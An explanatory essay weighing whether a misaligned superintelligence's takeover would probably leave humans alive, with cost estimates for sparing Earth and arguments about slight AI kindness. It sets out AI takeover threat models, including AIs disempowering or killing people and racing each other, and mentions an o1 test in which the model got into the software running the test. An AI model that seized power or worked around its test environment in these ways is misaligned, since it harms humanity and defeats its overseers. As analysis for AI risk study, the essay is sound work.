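# Whether likely human survival under a misaligned AI would lower the priority of AI risk

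## The argument from likely survival and the terms it uses

AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence will do grave and lasting harm to humanity. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person at almost every intellectual task, which might take control of the world from humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book on the subject *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Other researchers think a takeover is quite possible but expect that most people, or at least some, would go on living under the AI's rule. This raises the question of whether the world should worry less about a takeover if it would probably leave people alive.

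The argument from likely survival is a case for answering yes. Its steps are these:

1. Sparing humanity would cost a superintelligence almost nothing.
2. The superintelligence would probably have some slight reason to pay that cost.
3. So most people would probably survive a takeover.
4. AI risk matters mainly because AI could kill everyone.
5. So AI risk deserves a lower priority than it would if takeover meant death for all.

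Premise 1 concerns the share of its resources that an AI would give up by leaving people enough to live on. This share would be tiny for a superintelligence that controlled the whole Earth and, in time, other star systems. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that an AI with total power and no motive for keeping people alive would end up killing them, probably as a by-product of industry vast enough to boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for material. The motive in premise 2 could be slight kindness, meaning a willingness to use a tiny share of one's resources, such as a billionth or a trillionth, on what weaker beings want. Or the AI might expect some other powerful civilisation to give it something in return for keeping humans alive.

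Even if both hold, survival does not quite follow. Slight kindness mostly affects what an AI does once it is secure. People could still die in the struggle for control, or because the AI finds it safer to kill possible opponents, and Redwood Research thinks a very small motive would do little to prevent such deaths. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), doubts that an AI would let people live at all, because taking them apart for material seems easier to him than policing them in case they build a rival superintelligence.

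The phrase "most people would probably survive" is also ambiguous. It could mean that humanity would survive as a species, even if a large part of the population died, or it could make the much stronger claim that most people now alive would live through a takeover. Redwood Research thinks literal extinction is unlikely but still expects deaths on an enormous scale.

Premises 1 to 3 are predictions, so evidence about physics, how AI systems acquire their aims, and how the strong treat the weak can make them more or less likely. Premise 4 is a value judgement. No forecast can establish it, because two people can agree on everything that would happen after a takeover and still disagree about what would be bad about it. A person can therefore accept the first three premises and reject the conclusion.

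Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, guesses that a misaligned AI would probably have at least a slight reason to spare people, but he doubts that moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what anyone does very much. He notes that even if humans survived, they would lose power, and the future would probably be much less good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the argument from likely survival in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He deliberately limits his analysis to the interests of people alive today, leaving those of future generations for other work. Within that limit, he argues that the highest tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence is higher because such a system might well not kill everybody.

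Public warnings have made premise 4 easy to assume. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with prize-winning computer scientists, signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reproduces the statement. Someone who knew the subject only through that sentence could reasonably think that the main reason for concern disappears if AI will not kill everyone, although the signatories did not claim that extinction is the only thing wrong with a takeover.

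### Misaligned AI and takeover

A misaligned AI is one whose aims go seriously against what its developers intended. For example, a system trained to run a company's laboratories would be misaligned if it developed the aim of acquiring computing power for itself and hid this from the staff. A simple mistake, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong, does not count as misalignment.

An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world without humanity's agreement. Redwood Research does not count it as a takeover if AI systems pay people for power and largely keep their side of the bargain. It also excludes cases where digital descendants of human beings, such as working copies of human minds, hold an appreciable part of the power.

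The definition of AI takeover also excludes a dictator who seizes the world with the help of obedient AI systems. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats that danger separately and compares it with AI takeover. The definition does not require violence. An AI that disabled every army overnight without injuring anyone would still have taken over.

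### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Extinction is the death of every human being. If an AI's factories boil the oceans and a few thousand people live on in a sealed shelter, billions have died but humanity is not extinct. Some cases are harder to classify. Redwood Research counts a person as dead if an AI rewrites their mind without consent and leaves someone very different, but not if they willingly move from a body to a computer. It counts extinction as "from takeover" only if it happens within 300 years and because of the takeover.

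Disempowerment means that humans stay alive but permanently lose control of their collective future. People might still farm, marry and elect mayors while an AI decided, for good, how many of them there could be and whether any could leave the Earth. They would be disempowered even if they were comfortable. In *Levels of Doom*, Vladimir Nesov's essay on the vocabulary of AI risk, a good future is one in which people have the resources and freedom to become far more capable beings themselves if they choose, with no fixed ceiling. An AI that kept humans contented in what Nesov calls "purely ornamental roles" would not offer them that.

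An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The idea goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition matters a great deal to the argument from likely survival. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) illustrates it with the giant panda. People conserve giant pandas and the species survives, but pandas have no say in how much forest they get or in anything else humans do with the planet. If a misaligned superintelligence disempowered humanity, conserved *Homo sapiens* in the same way, and made a future of almost no value out of everything else it controlled, that would be an existential catastrophe even though the human species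 survived.

In the panda case, humanity loses control and the AI makes nearly nothing worthwhile of the future. If the AI instead made the future very good, it would be less clear whether the outcome was an existential catastrophe, since Bostrom's wording covers intelligent life that originated on Earth, which might include an AI. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that even the replacement of humanity by AI need not be an existential catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that large numbers of beings with good lives exist afterwards. Forethought accordingly calls human extinction neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe.

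Greaves uses such a broad concept because people who study the worst outcomes of new technology worry about several that leave survivors. These include a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level forever, and a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. She proposes counting any event that is about as bad as premature extinction. That standard works only if premature extinction would itself be enormously bad, and she acknowledges that philosophers dispute this. Some give reducing suffering strong priority over creating happiness. Others think the harm humans do to animals outweighs the good in human lives. Someone with such views might be less troubled by extinction than by survival under a cruel and permanent regime, and so would reject premise 4 for a quite different reason from Greenblatt's.

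The word "drastic" is also a problem, because humanity's potential could be very large. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. One participant in the forum discussion of *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* put it at about four billion galaxies. ("Bailey" is debaters' slang for the bolder claim that someone really wants to advance.) If an AI took those galaxies and left humanity the Solar System, people could have long and happy lives for ages, but the loss would still be drastic compared with what was possible. Some participants found it absurd to put that outcome in the same category as the violent death of everyone. One suggested reserving "drastic" for the loss of more than 99.999% of humanity's potential, since even 1% of it would be an extraordinarily good future.

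### Doom

People who work on AI often ask each other for their p(doom), meaning their probability of an AI catastrophe, but often don't say whether it includes disempowerment. Bostrom uses the term for the probability that AI causes human extinction or, more generally, for the fraction of the population that one should expect to die when someone launches a superintelligence. Under that definition, a takeover that kills nobody doesn't raise p(doom). Two researchers with identical forecasts, who both expect disempowerment and think extinction unlikely, could therefore report a high and a low p(doom) because only one of them counts disempowerment.

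*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers what they meant by "doom." (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can.) About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. A poll of so few volunteers can't show how most people use the word, but it does show that counting disempowerment as doom is far from universal, even among readers who follow the subject. One participant said it would still be doom if an AI took control without bloodshed, gently kept humans from settling space, and quickly raised human welfare, because of what would be lost in the long-term future.

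The ambiguity causes problems in argument as well as in polling. Nesov points out in *Levels of Doom* that Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting extinction are largely reasons to expect humans to lose control, and that many of them still apply if the AI cares just enough to keep people alive. An objection that refutes only the prediction of extinction therefore leaves most of the case unanswered, at least for anyone who thinks disempowerment is comparably bad.

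### Whose interests count, and how much

Much of the disagreement over premise 4 is about whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters for how it affects particular people, here those alive today. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count as well. In judging a ten-year pause that makes AI catastrophe less likely, someone with a person-affecting view weighs the living people it might save against those who would die during the pause of cancer or old age that a well-behaved superintelligence might have cured. Someone with an impersonal view also counts every later generation that a catastrophe would keep from existing.

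The person-affecting view supports premise 4 fairly directly, since early death is about the worst thing that could happen to most people now living. It does not guarantee the premise, because living people also care about freedom and their children's prospects, and Redwood Research allows that an AI could do things to them that are as bad as death or worse. On an impersonal view, the use of the cosmic endowment matters a great deal, and some who hold that view think humanity would lose nearly all the value at stake whether or not anyone survived.

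How much the endowment matters depends on whether value is linear or bounded. Linear value grows in proportion to the resources well used, so a thousand flourishing galaxies are a thousand times as good as one. Bounded value levels off towards a ceiling. Forethought writes one bounded view as V = f(Σvᵢ), where Σvᵢ is the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives and f is a function that keeps rising but never passes a fixed limit. Forethought illustrates the appeal of a ceiling with a world of a hundred billion people living freely and happily on an unspoilt Earth or beyond it. On a common-sense view, that world is close to the best possible one, even though it would use only a tiny part of the cosmic endowment.

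The argument also depends on discount rates. A discount rate is the yearly rate at which an agent counts later benefits for less than earlier ones. At 3% a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit today, and the settlement of distant galaxies counts for almost nothing. One participant in the discussion of *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* suggested that the meaning of "doom" drifted because the people who first studied existential risk had unusually low discount rates and those who joined later did not. An AI could also have a discount rate. If the rate were very high, even a month's delay in its expansion to spare human lives might seem a large loss to the AI, which bears on premise 1.

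### What "priority" means

The priority of AI risk is how much money, talent and delay preventing takeover deserves compared with other aims, such as work on pandemics, nuclear war and other AI issues. Forethought, for instance, wants more attention to the rights of digital minds, the governance of space and the distribution of power after AGI. Premise 5 is comparative, so someone who accepts it could still want the world to spend far more on preventing takeover than it does now.

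Forethought also provides a formula that helps to locate the dispute. The good that an action does by making existential catastrophe less likely is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b

where Pₓ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe if someone takes the action, P_b is that probability if they waste the time or money instead, and K_b is the expected value, in that second case, of a future without catastrophe, measured against a future with one. As long as a takeover counts as a catastrophe whether or not people live through it, likely survival leaves the two probabilities alone. It can lower the priority only by making K_b smaller, on the ground that a catastrophe with living people in it is less bad than one without. How much smaller is a question for ethics as much as for forecasting.

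Delay is the most contentious of the three downsides. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that a superintelligence which did what its makers intended might prevent most of these deaths. Advocates of delay usually reply that the lives lost in waiting are negligible beside a catastrophe that could wipe out all future generations, an argument that *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* sets out in order to criticise. If humans would survive a takeover and go on having children, advocates of delay would instead have to argue that what future generations would lose by not controlling their future is enough to justify the delay.

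## Physical estimates: what sparing humanity would cost

Premise 1 of the argument from likely survival is that a superintelligence would lose almost nothing by sparing humanity. An AI that spared people would give up some sunlight, spend some effort looking after them, and expand a little more slowly. For most AIs, the delay would be a far greater loss than the sunlight or the effort.

### Sunlight and upkeep

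A superintelligence that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement that physicists call a Dyson sphere. Earth would freeze or lose its plant life unless the AI let some light through. To work out how much, imagine a sphere centred on the Sun and just large enough to reach Earth. All of the Sun's light crosses that sphere, and Earth intercepts only a disc of it. If R is Earth's radius (6.4 million metres) and d is its distance from the Sun (150 billion metres), Earth's share of the light is

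πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. He agrees that the cost is small, but he denies that this alone would give an AI any reason to pay it.

Besides leaving a gap in the collectors, the AI would have to direct their heat away from Earth. The collectors would give off the energy they absorbed as infrared heat, and some of it would otherwise reach Earth on top of its sunlight. David Denkenberger, who ran the forum poll on the meaning of "doom", takes this into account and still considers the continuing cost negligible.

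People need much less energy than the whole planet receives. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts. The Sun puts out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so this is 2 parts in a million billion of its output. Growing food takes much more energy, because crops capture only a small part of the light that falls on them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, a study of how much a spacefaring civilisation could ever reach, puts humanity's entire present power use at about 12 trillion watts, or 3 parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output.

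The AI might also have to police people in case they built a rival superintelligence, which Soares thinks would be harder than killing them. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, the researcher Carl Shulman replies that several superintelligent guards for every person would take few resources compared with keeping the person's body running. A hundred guards per person, each using as much power as a human body, would need 80 trillion watts. That is 2 parts in 10 trillion of the Sun's output, so Soares's point matters little for an AI that already has the Sun's energy. It matters more for a weaker AI still fighting for control.

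These figures are all shares of one star's output. Ord estimates that the stars a civilisation starting from Earth could reach put out about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts in total. Giving humanity the whole Sun for as long as it burned would deprive the AI of about one part in a hundred billion billion of that output.

### Why delay costs more

Nearly all the power that machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can only get rid of heat by radiating it into space. If an AI's factories released a tenth as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, they would be using about a thousand times as much power as humanity does now. The planet would warm by six or seven degrees Celsius, before counting effects such as extra water vapour that would add to the warming. If the factories' power use then doubled every month, the warming would reach about 45 degrees after three months.

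The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers this kind of climate damage a more plausible and much more important danger than a Dyson sphere. An AI could avoid the damage by slowing its growth on Earth or doing more of its building in space. Either choice would probably delay its first spacecraft to other galaxies and every later arrival.

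Lateness matters because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate. Each year some galaxies become too distant for anything leaving Earth to reach, even at the speed of light. Ord puts the present limit at 16.5 billion light years away, and it shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the reachable universe lost each year is about

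3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) = 1 / 5.5 billion

which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. The reachable region contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, so about three slip away every year. The costs of different delays follow from this rate:

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion | 0.01 |
| One month | 1 part in 60 billion | 0.25 |
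| One year | 1 part in 5 billion | 3 |
| Three years | 1 part in 1.7 billion | 9 |

A single month of delay would cost the AI over a billion times as much as giving humanity the Sun for good.

Ord's total of 20 billion galaxies is larger than the four billion that a forum participant gave for the cosmic endowment. Ord's figure assumes travel at light speed. At a little under 60% of that speed, the total would be about four billion. The shares in the table would hardly change, because Ord finds that delay reduces the number of reachable galaxies by about the same proportion at any speed from 2% to 100% of light speed.

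### How the published estimates compare

Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. At Ord's rate, that range corresponds to between five years and just under two days of delay. Christiano thinks keeping Earth livable would slow an AI by more like a month than a year, and both of those delays fall well inside the range.

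Ryan Greenblatt's figures fit as well. In Redwood Research's notes, he estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would use well below a billionth of its eventual resources. Even a full year's delay would take up only a fifth of a billionth. Elsewhere he has guessed that preserving Earth would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. Three years would take up 0.6 billionths, only just within his estimate that preserving the planet would probably use less than a billionth.

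Denkenberger also expects a delay of about a month, but he estimates that the AI would lose only roughly a trillionth of its resources. At Ord's rate, the loss would be about 17 times as large. The difference matters little to the argument, since an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources could accept either loss. An AI willing to give up only a trillionth could wait less than two days at Ord's rate.

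The more important disagreement is about how long the delay would last. Greenblatt imagines an AI expanding at full speed until it could build shelters, pausing only while it moved people into them, and then continuing. Preserving the planet is harder, because the AI would have to build much of its industry with material from the Moon, Mercury or other bodies. One objection to Greenblatt's estimate is that starting with this material instead of Earth's could cause delays that are hard to avoid. Nobody has designed such an industry in enough detail to settle the matter.

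Christiano adds that the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, would suggest a delay of hours or days. He finds those views implausible, but they imply that an AI would become extremely capable very quickly, so it could also protect people quickly. If so, the researchers best known for expecting extinction should also expect the shortest delay from preventing it, and their case has to rest on what an AI would want.

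Soares mentions one gain from destroying life on Earth. He recalls, without having redone the calculation, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as that square metre receives from the Sun in a day. An AI could use the extra energy to launch its spacecraft sooner. If it already collected all of Earth's sunlight, burning the biosphere would give it about ten more days' worth of energy. Even if this brought every launch forward by ten days, the gain would be about 5 parts in a trillion. Christiano calls the energy in the biosphere a rounding error compared with what the AI would lose from slower industry.

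Ord's rate leaves out the starlight wasted while an AI waits. The Sun will burn for about five billion more years, so a year of its light is roughly another one part in 5 billion of what remains. If starlight were the AI's main source of energy, the total loss from waiting might double. Ord thinks the lost starlight could be insignificant, because stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas an AI that could harness matter spiralling into a black hole could get 5.7% of that matter's mass as energy.

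The estimates also depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy driving the universe's accelerating expansion keeps a constant density. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit to how many galaxies an AI could reach, and a delay would matter less. If dark energy grew stronger, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, so the AI would have limited time to act and each month would matter more. Ord says that current measurements fit the standard model but do not yet exclude the alternatives.

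### What each form of survival would cost

An AI could keep people alive without leaving the Earth intact. Greenblatt ranks an intact Earth as needing the most resources, followed by shelters and then digital copies, which an AI would make by scanning people's brains and running the scans as software. Whether a copied person has survived is a separate question. An AI could also freeze people and revive them later, but Redwood Research gives no estimate for this.

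| Form of survival | Main cause of delay | Approximate cost to a patient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intact Earth | Moving heavy industry off the planet | Up to 6 parts in 10 billion, for a delay of up to three years |
| People in shelters | Building the shelters and moving everyone in | About 1 part in 60 billion for a month, or 1 in 5 billion for a year |
| Digital copies | Finding and scanning everyone | Perhaps 1 part in a trillion, or about two days |
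| Frozen bodies | Finding, freezing and storing everyone | Unknown, but probably no more than shelters |

The estimate for frozen bodies is inferred from the work involved. The AI would still have to reach everyone before the planet became too hot, but it would not have to provide air, food or living space afterwards. It would also need a way to revive people, but it could develop that later.

Digital copies might save less than the table suggests, because an AI would have to find people before scanning them, just as it would before moving them into shelters. Greenblatt has guessed that keeping people physically alive could take anywhere from the same amount of resources as keeping digital copies to a thousand times as much. His published figures of a trillionth for copies and a one-month delay for shelters imply a ratio of about 17.

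How humans survive also affects other species. An AI that cared only about people could boil the oceans once everyone was safely in shelters. If it also wanted whales and chimpanzees to survive, it would need to preserve their habitats or build replacements. The resources this required would be closer to what the AI would give up by leaving Earth intact.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that shelter would take a lot of resources just when people needed it. Today air is free and food is cheap because a working planet supplies them. Once machines start taking the planet apart, breathable air and protected living space become complicated manufactured goods, and an AI that cared only a little might not provide them. The objection is consistent with the small shares in the table, which compare the resources needed to spare humanity with everything the AI will eventually own. In its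 first months the AI might own little beyond Earth, and leaving the planet intact would mean giving up much of what it had. The small shares make survival more likely only if the AI cares enough about the distant future to be patient.

### When the AI is impatient

Suppose an impatient AI has a yearly discount rate of r. A delay of t years makes every future benefit arrive t years later, so each is worth only e^(−rt) times as much as before. The share of value lost is

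1 − e^(−rt) ≈ r × t

when rt is small. At 5% a year, one month of delay costs 0.05 × 1/12, or about 0.4%. That is roughly 250 million times the loss that a perfectly patient AI would suffer from receding galaxies. A year's delay would cost the impatient AI about 5% of everything it valued, and three years would cost about 14%.

As galaxies recede, each year of delay puts one part in 5 billion of an AI's potential resources out of reach. Even a discount rate just above 0.00000002% a year would cause a larger loss. Redwood Research says that a tiny motive to spare people might no longer protect them if a month's delay lost the AI much more than one part in a million. The loss reaches one part in a million at a discount rate of about 0.0012% a year. Economists often use rates of 3% to 5% for human projects, which are thousands of times higher. Claims that sparing humanity would lose an AI only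 a billionth of what it could gain therefore assume an AI far more patient than almost any human institution.

An AI that cares equally about good outcomes at any date could be this patient. There is also some reason to expect patience in an AI that has taken over. Redwood Research argues that a very impatient AI would gain less from a takeover, since much of the value would be gone by the time it won. It would also be more willing to accept a deal from humans. An impatient AI is therefore less likely to take over, though one that expected to win within weeks could be quite impatient and still find the attempt worthwhile.

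Danger can have the same effect as impatience. If an AI faced a 1% chance each year of losing everything to an enemy, it would have reason to treat a year's delay as a loss of about 1%, even if it didn't otherwise care when benefits arrived. If a month's delay added a one-in-a-million chance of total defeat, the expected loss would be about 60,000 times the loss from the galaxies lost in that month. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could cut the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If he is right, then once an AI was secure, the danger from humans would add little to what it gave up by sparing them. Other AIs might be a greater danger.

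### When AIs race each other

The estimates so far assume that a single AI controls the future. If it expands a month later, it still gets almost everything it would have had. If several AIs are competing, a delay could let a rival take much of the future.

Suppose two equally strong AIs are building factories and weapons, and each doubles its industry every 30 days. One pauses for three days to move people to safety, which leaves it about 7% smaller than the other. If both double every week, the same pause leaves it about 26% smaller. In a close war, either gap might decide who wins, so the AI that pauses alone could lose everything, even though the two would lose almost nothing if they both paused for three days.

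Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. The AIs could kill people by seizing resources for the war or by growing too fast for Earth's climate, even if each would prefer to keep people alive. Redwood Research likewise lists an industrial race without effective coordination among the cases where a very small motive to spare humanity might not be enough.

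Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. Even evenly matched AIs would have good reason to avoid a war that destroyed much of what they wanted. They could agree to divide the universe and to pause together while they moved people to safety. If each could check that the others were keeping to the agreement, the loss from a month's pause would fall back to one part in 60 billion for patient AIs. But the agreement would have to include humanity, and one participant in the discussion of Soares's essay points out that the AIs could just as easily divide everything and leave people out.

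## Theoretical arguments: whether an AI would pay that cost

A patient and secure AI would have to give up very little to spare humanity, but it would still need a reason to do so, whether slight kindness or compensation from another powerful party. Soares and Greenblatt agree that an AI without such a reason would end up killing everyone, but they disagree about how likely an AI is to have one.

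### The indifferent AI

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* for people who expect an AI that is indifferent to humanity to leave humans alone. He argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and material. The AI can use both the Sun and the biosphere, so each only has to yield more than it takes to collect. An indifferent AI gives no weight to the deaths that follow, so even a tiny gain would be enough reason to take the biosphere.

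People might hope to survive by being useful to an AI. The principle of comparative advantage seems to support this, since it shows that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives an example. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 of both and makes its own, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

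So Freedonia saves an hour by trading. But the principle only compares trading with not trading, and Freedonia might save far more by seizing Sylvania's land. People would be worth keeping only if they could use Earth's sunlight to serve a superintelligence's goals better than it could itself. Soares adds that the AI could use the material in people's bodies to build a better trading partner, or a machine that needs nothing in return.

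Yudkowsky's comparison with asking Bernard Arnault for $77 addresses only the claim, made by some people who want AI to advance faster, that the Solar System is so large that superintelligences would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky replies that being able to afford something is no reason to buy it. Arnault's fortune would cover about 2.2 billion purchases at $77 each, but there are far more things than that he could buy. Even if he spent it all at random, he would almost certainly miss any particular one.

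Several readers objected to the example of Arnault, who has given tens of millions of dollars to charity. One thought he would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. Another answered that Arnault picks his own causes, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that humanity isn't an obvious cause for an AI to pick. This exchange is about what Arnault or an AI would care about, so it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point. For the same reason, his comparison can't show that an AI wouldn't want to use resources to keep humans alive.

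The indifference argument also assumes that the AI always has a use for more energy. An easygoing AI might take a few gigawatts and stop. Yudkowsky thinks companies would not settle for such a system, because they want AI that keeps working at hard problems. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the computer the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model got into the software that controlled the test, started a new copy of the broken machine, and had it print the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, but it doesn't show that an AI would always want more energy.

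He argues more generally that training might give an AI a goal with a hundred parts, at least one of which would probably benefit from a little more energy, however much the AI already had. That one part would be enough to make the AI want the Sun's whole output. Christiano's case for kindness has much the same form. If an AI has many concerns, one of them may well be for people.

### The case for slight kindness

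In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that an AI would gain so little by killing people that almost any preference about them would outweigh it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Societies readily spend more than that on aims that matter little to most people, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that few people still believe in.

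Christiano also expects an AI's preferences to form messily. Suppose an AI ended up with 1,000 separate concerns, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being kind. If those chances were independent, the probability of at least one kind concern would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If instead all 1,000 concerns came from the same source and were kind or unkind together, the probability would be only 0.1%. The argument therefore depends on how varied an AI's concerns are, as well as how many it has.

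As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky answers that humans became kind through an unusual series of accidents, which machine learning would not repeat. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, could not keep exact track of who was related to whom, understood other people partly by feeling what they felt, and developed religions that preached concern for strangers. Christiano takes the same list to suggest that kindness does not need one rare cause. If many separate influences each made humans somewhat kinder, other minds would probably have their own influences towards kindness. AI systems, for instance, learn from human writing and receive rewards for treating people well.

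A tiny amount of kindness would also barely handicap an AI, so there would be little pressure in training to remove it. Christiano accepts that this could change if training went on for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability. Competition after training might also remove it. One participant worried that AIs would design their own successors for many generations, and that those best at seizing resources would crowd out the rest before they learned to cooperate. Another replied that a kind AI could do whatever was necessary to compete and be kind once it was secure. That works for an AI with long-term aims, provided people are still alive when it becomes secure.

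A faint preference can also work against humans. Christiano mentions AIs that dislike humans, or that want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggested an AI that wanted to improve Earth by a crude measure such as beauty or economic growth, and found that the planet scored higher without people. Greenblatt replied that an AI could usually do what it liked with Earth and give up little by keeping people alive elsewhere. This answers the data centre case, but not the case of an AI that objects to humans wherever they are.

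### Kindness that would not help

Soares considers it almost as hard to make an AI care a tiny amount about people in the right way as to make it share human values fully. For example, an AI could satisfy people's preferences by granting their wishes literally, and perhaps only the most careful people would survive the results. It is also unclear whether an AI that gave a baby what the baby wanted would let the baby grow up. Human parents settle this question without much thought, but Soares doubts that an AI would share the assumptions they rely on.

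Soares also thinks that an AI willing to devote a few resources to humanity might use them on something similar that it liked better. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he imagines humans who set out to preserve the natural world but also want to end the suffering of wild animals. They might alter nature so deeply that little of the original remained. An AI that cared about "something kinda like humans" might likewise keep an improved facsimile of humanity, which Soares doesn't count as survival.

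Oliver Habryka, another participant in the exchange, expects a mind's idea of kindness to change as it becomes more capable. An AI might conclude that the kindest policy was to consider every mind that could exist, which would give people already alive no special claim. He compares this to people who stopped trying to please the gods of the sky. They did not feel they had become less caring, because they no longer believed the gods existed.

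Christiano answers that this makes ordinary kindness sound much harder than it is. If humans wanted to help a weaker species that could talk to them, and the species hated their plan, most people would try something else. They could tell that the species did not want to die without a complete theory of what it would want after ideal reflection. Christiano grants that some utilitarians, who aim at the greatest total welfare, might go ahead anyway, but he considers them unusual. He also doubts that humans who thought for a very long time would give up 99% of their kindness towards existing creatures.

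Nesov suggests an even simpler form of kindness, which is to leave people alone. The AI would set aside a place and some resources for them and keep outside influences from corrupting that place. It would need to distinguish humanity's affairs from its own, but it would not have to decide what was good for anyone.

The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to expect that a misaligned AI would warp existing people in some direction it preferred instead of killing them. That is not much comfort, since Greenblatt would count many such changes as deaths. The outcome depends heavily on what the AI cares about. An AI that likes humans as a kind of thing could replace everyone now alive with humans it liked better, but replacing them would not satisfy an AI that cares about the wishes of those particular people.

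### Slight caring and slight shares

Even an AI that values living people might not use any resources to keep them alive. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared this to someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. If the two fruits cost the same, that person buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but prefer having a few more galaxies to having humans.

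To see how much this matters, suppose there are three AIs that can each reach 20 billion galaxies. Sparing humanity would delay each AI by a year, and it would lose three galaxies as a result.

The proportional AI cares only about how the universe's matter ends up arranged, and values what it builds in proportion to the amount. It values a living humanity as much as a hundredth of a galaxy, or about a billion stars, filled with whatever it likes best. If it destroys Earth, its total is 20,000,000,000 galaxies' worth of value. If it spares Earth, it loses 3 galaxies to the delay and gains 0.01 from humanity's survival, for a total of 19,999,999,997.01, so it destroys Earth. If each region of the universe held a thousand times as many galaxies, it would lose 3,000 galaxies to the same delay and be even less inclined to wait.

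The fixed-share AI gives each of its concerns a set fraction of whatever it owns. This can happen when every further galaxy spent on a concern adds less than the one before. One formula with this property is

U = Σ wᵢ ln xᵢ

where xᵢ is the amount spent on concern i, wᵢ is the weight of that concern, and the weights add up to 1. With total resources R, the AI does best by choosing xᵢ = wᵢR. A weight of one billionth therefore gives humanity a budget of 20 galaxies, easily enough for a year's delay. A weight of one trillionth gives 0.02 galaxies, which covers about two days.

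The restrained AI has no desire for the final universe to contain people and would never create any. But it considers killing existing beings as bad as losing 1,000 galaxies, so it readily accepts the loss of three.

| AI | Most it would give up to spare humanity | Does it accept a year's delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, values humanity at 0.01 galaxies | 0.01 galaxies | No |
| Fixed-share, one billionth for humanity | 20 galaxies | Yes |
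| Fixed-share, one trillionth for humanity | 0.02 galaxies | No, but it might make digital copies |
| Restrained, counts killing as a loss of 1,000 galaxies | 1,000 galaxies | Yes |

If waiting added a one-in-ten-million chance of losing everything to a rival, the restrained AI's expected loss would be 2,000 galaxies, and it would kill humans rather than wait.

Greenblatt agrees that an AI like the proportional one would not keep humans alive. He would call its attitude a slight preference. He defines slight caring as still being willing to give up a tiny share of one's resources after discovering how much those resources could achieve. He says this willingness need not come from diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, because they care about what they do to existing people as well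 as how matter ends up arranged.

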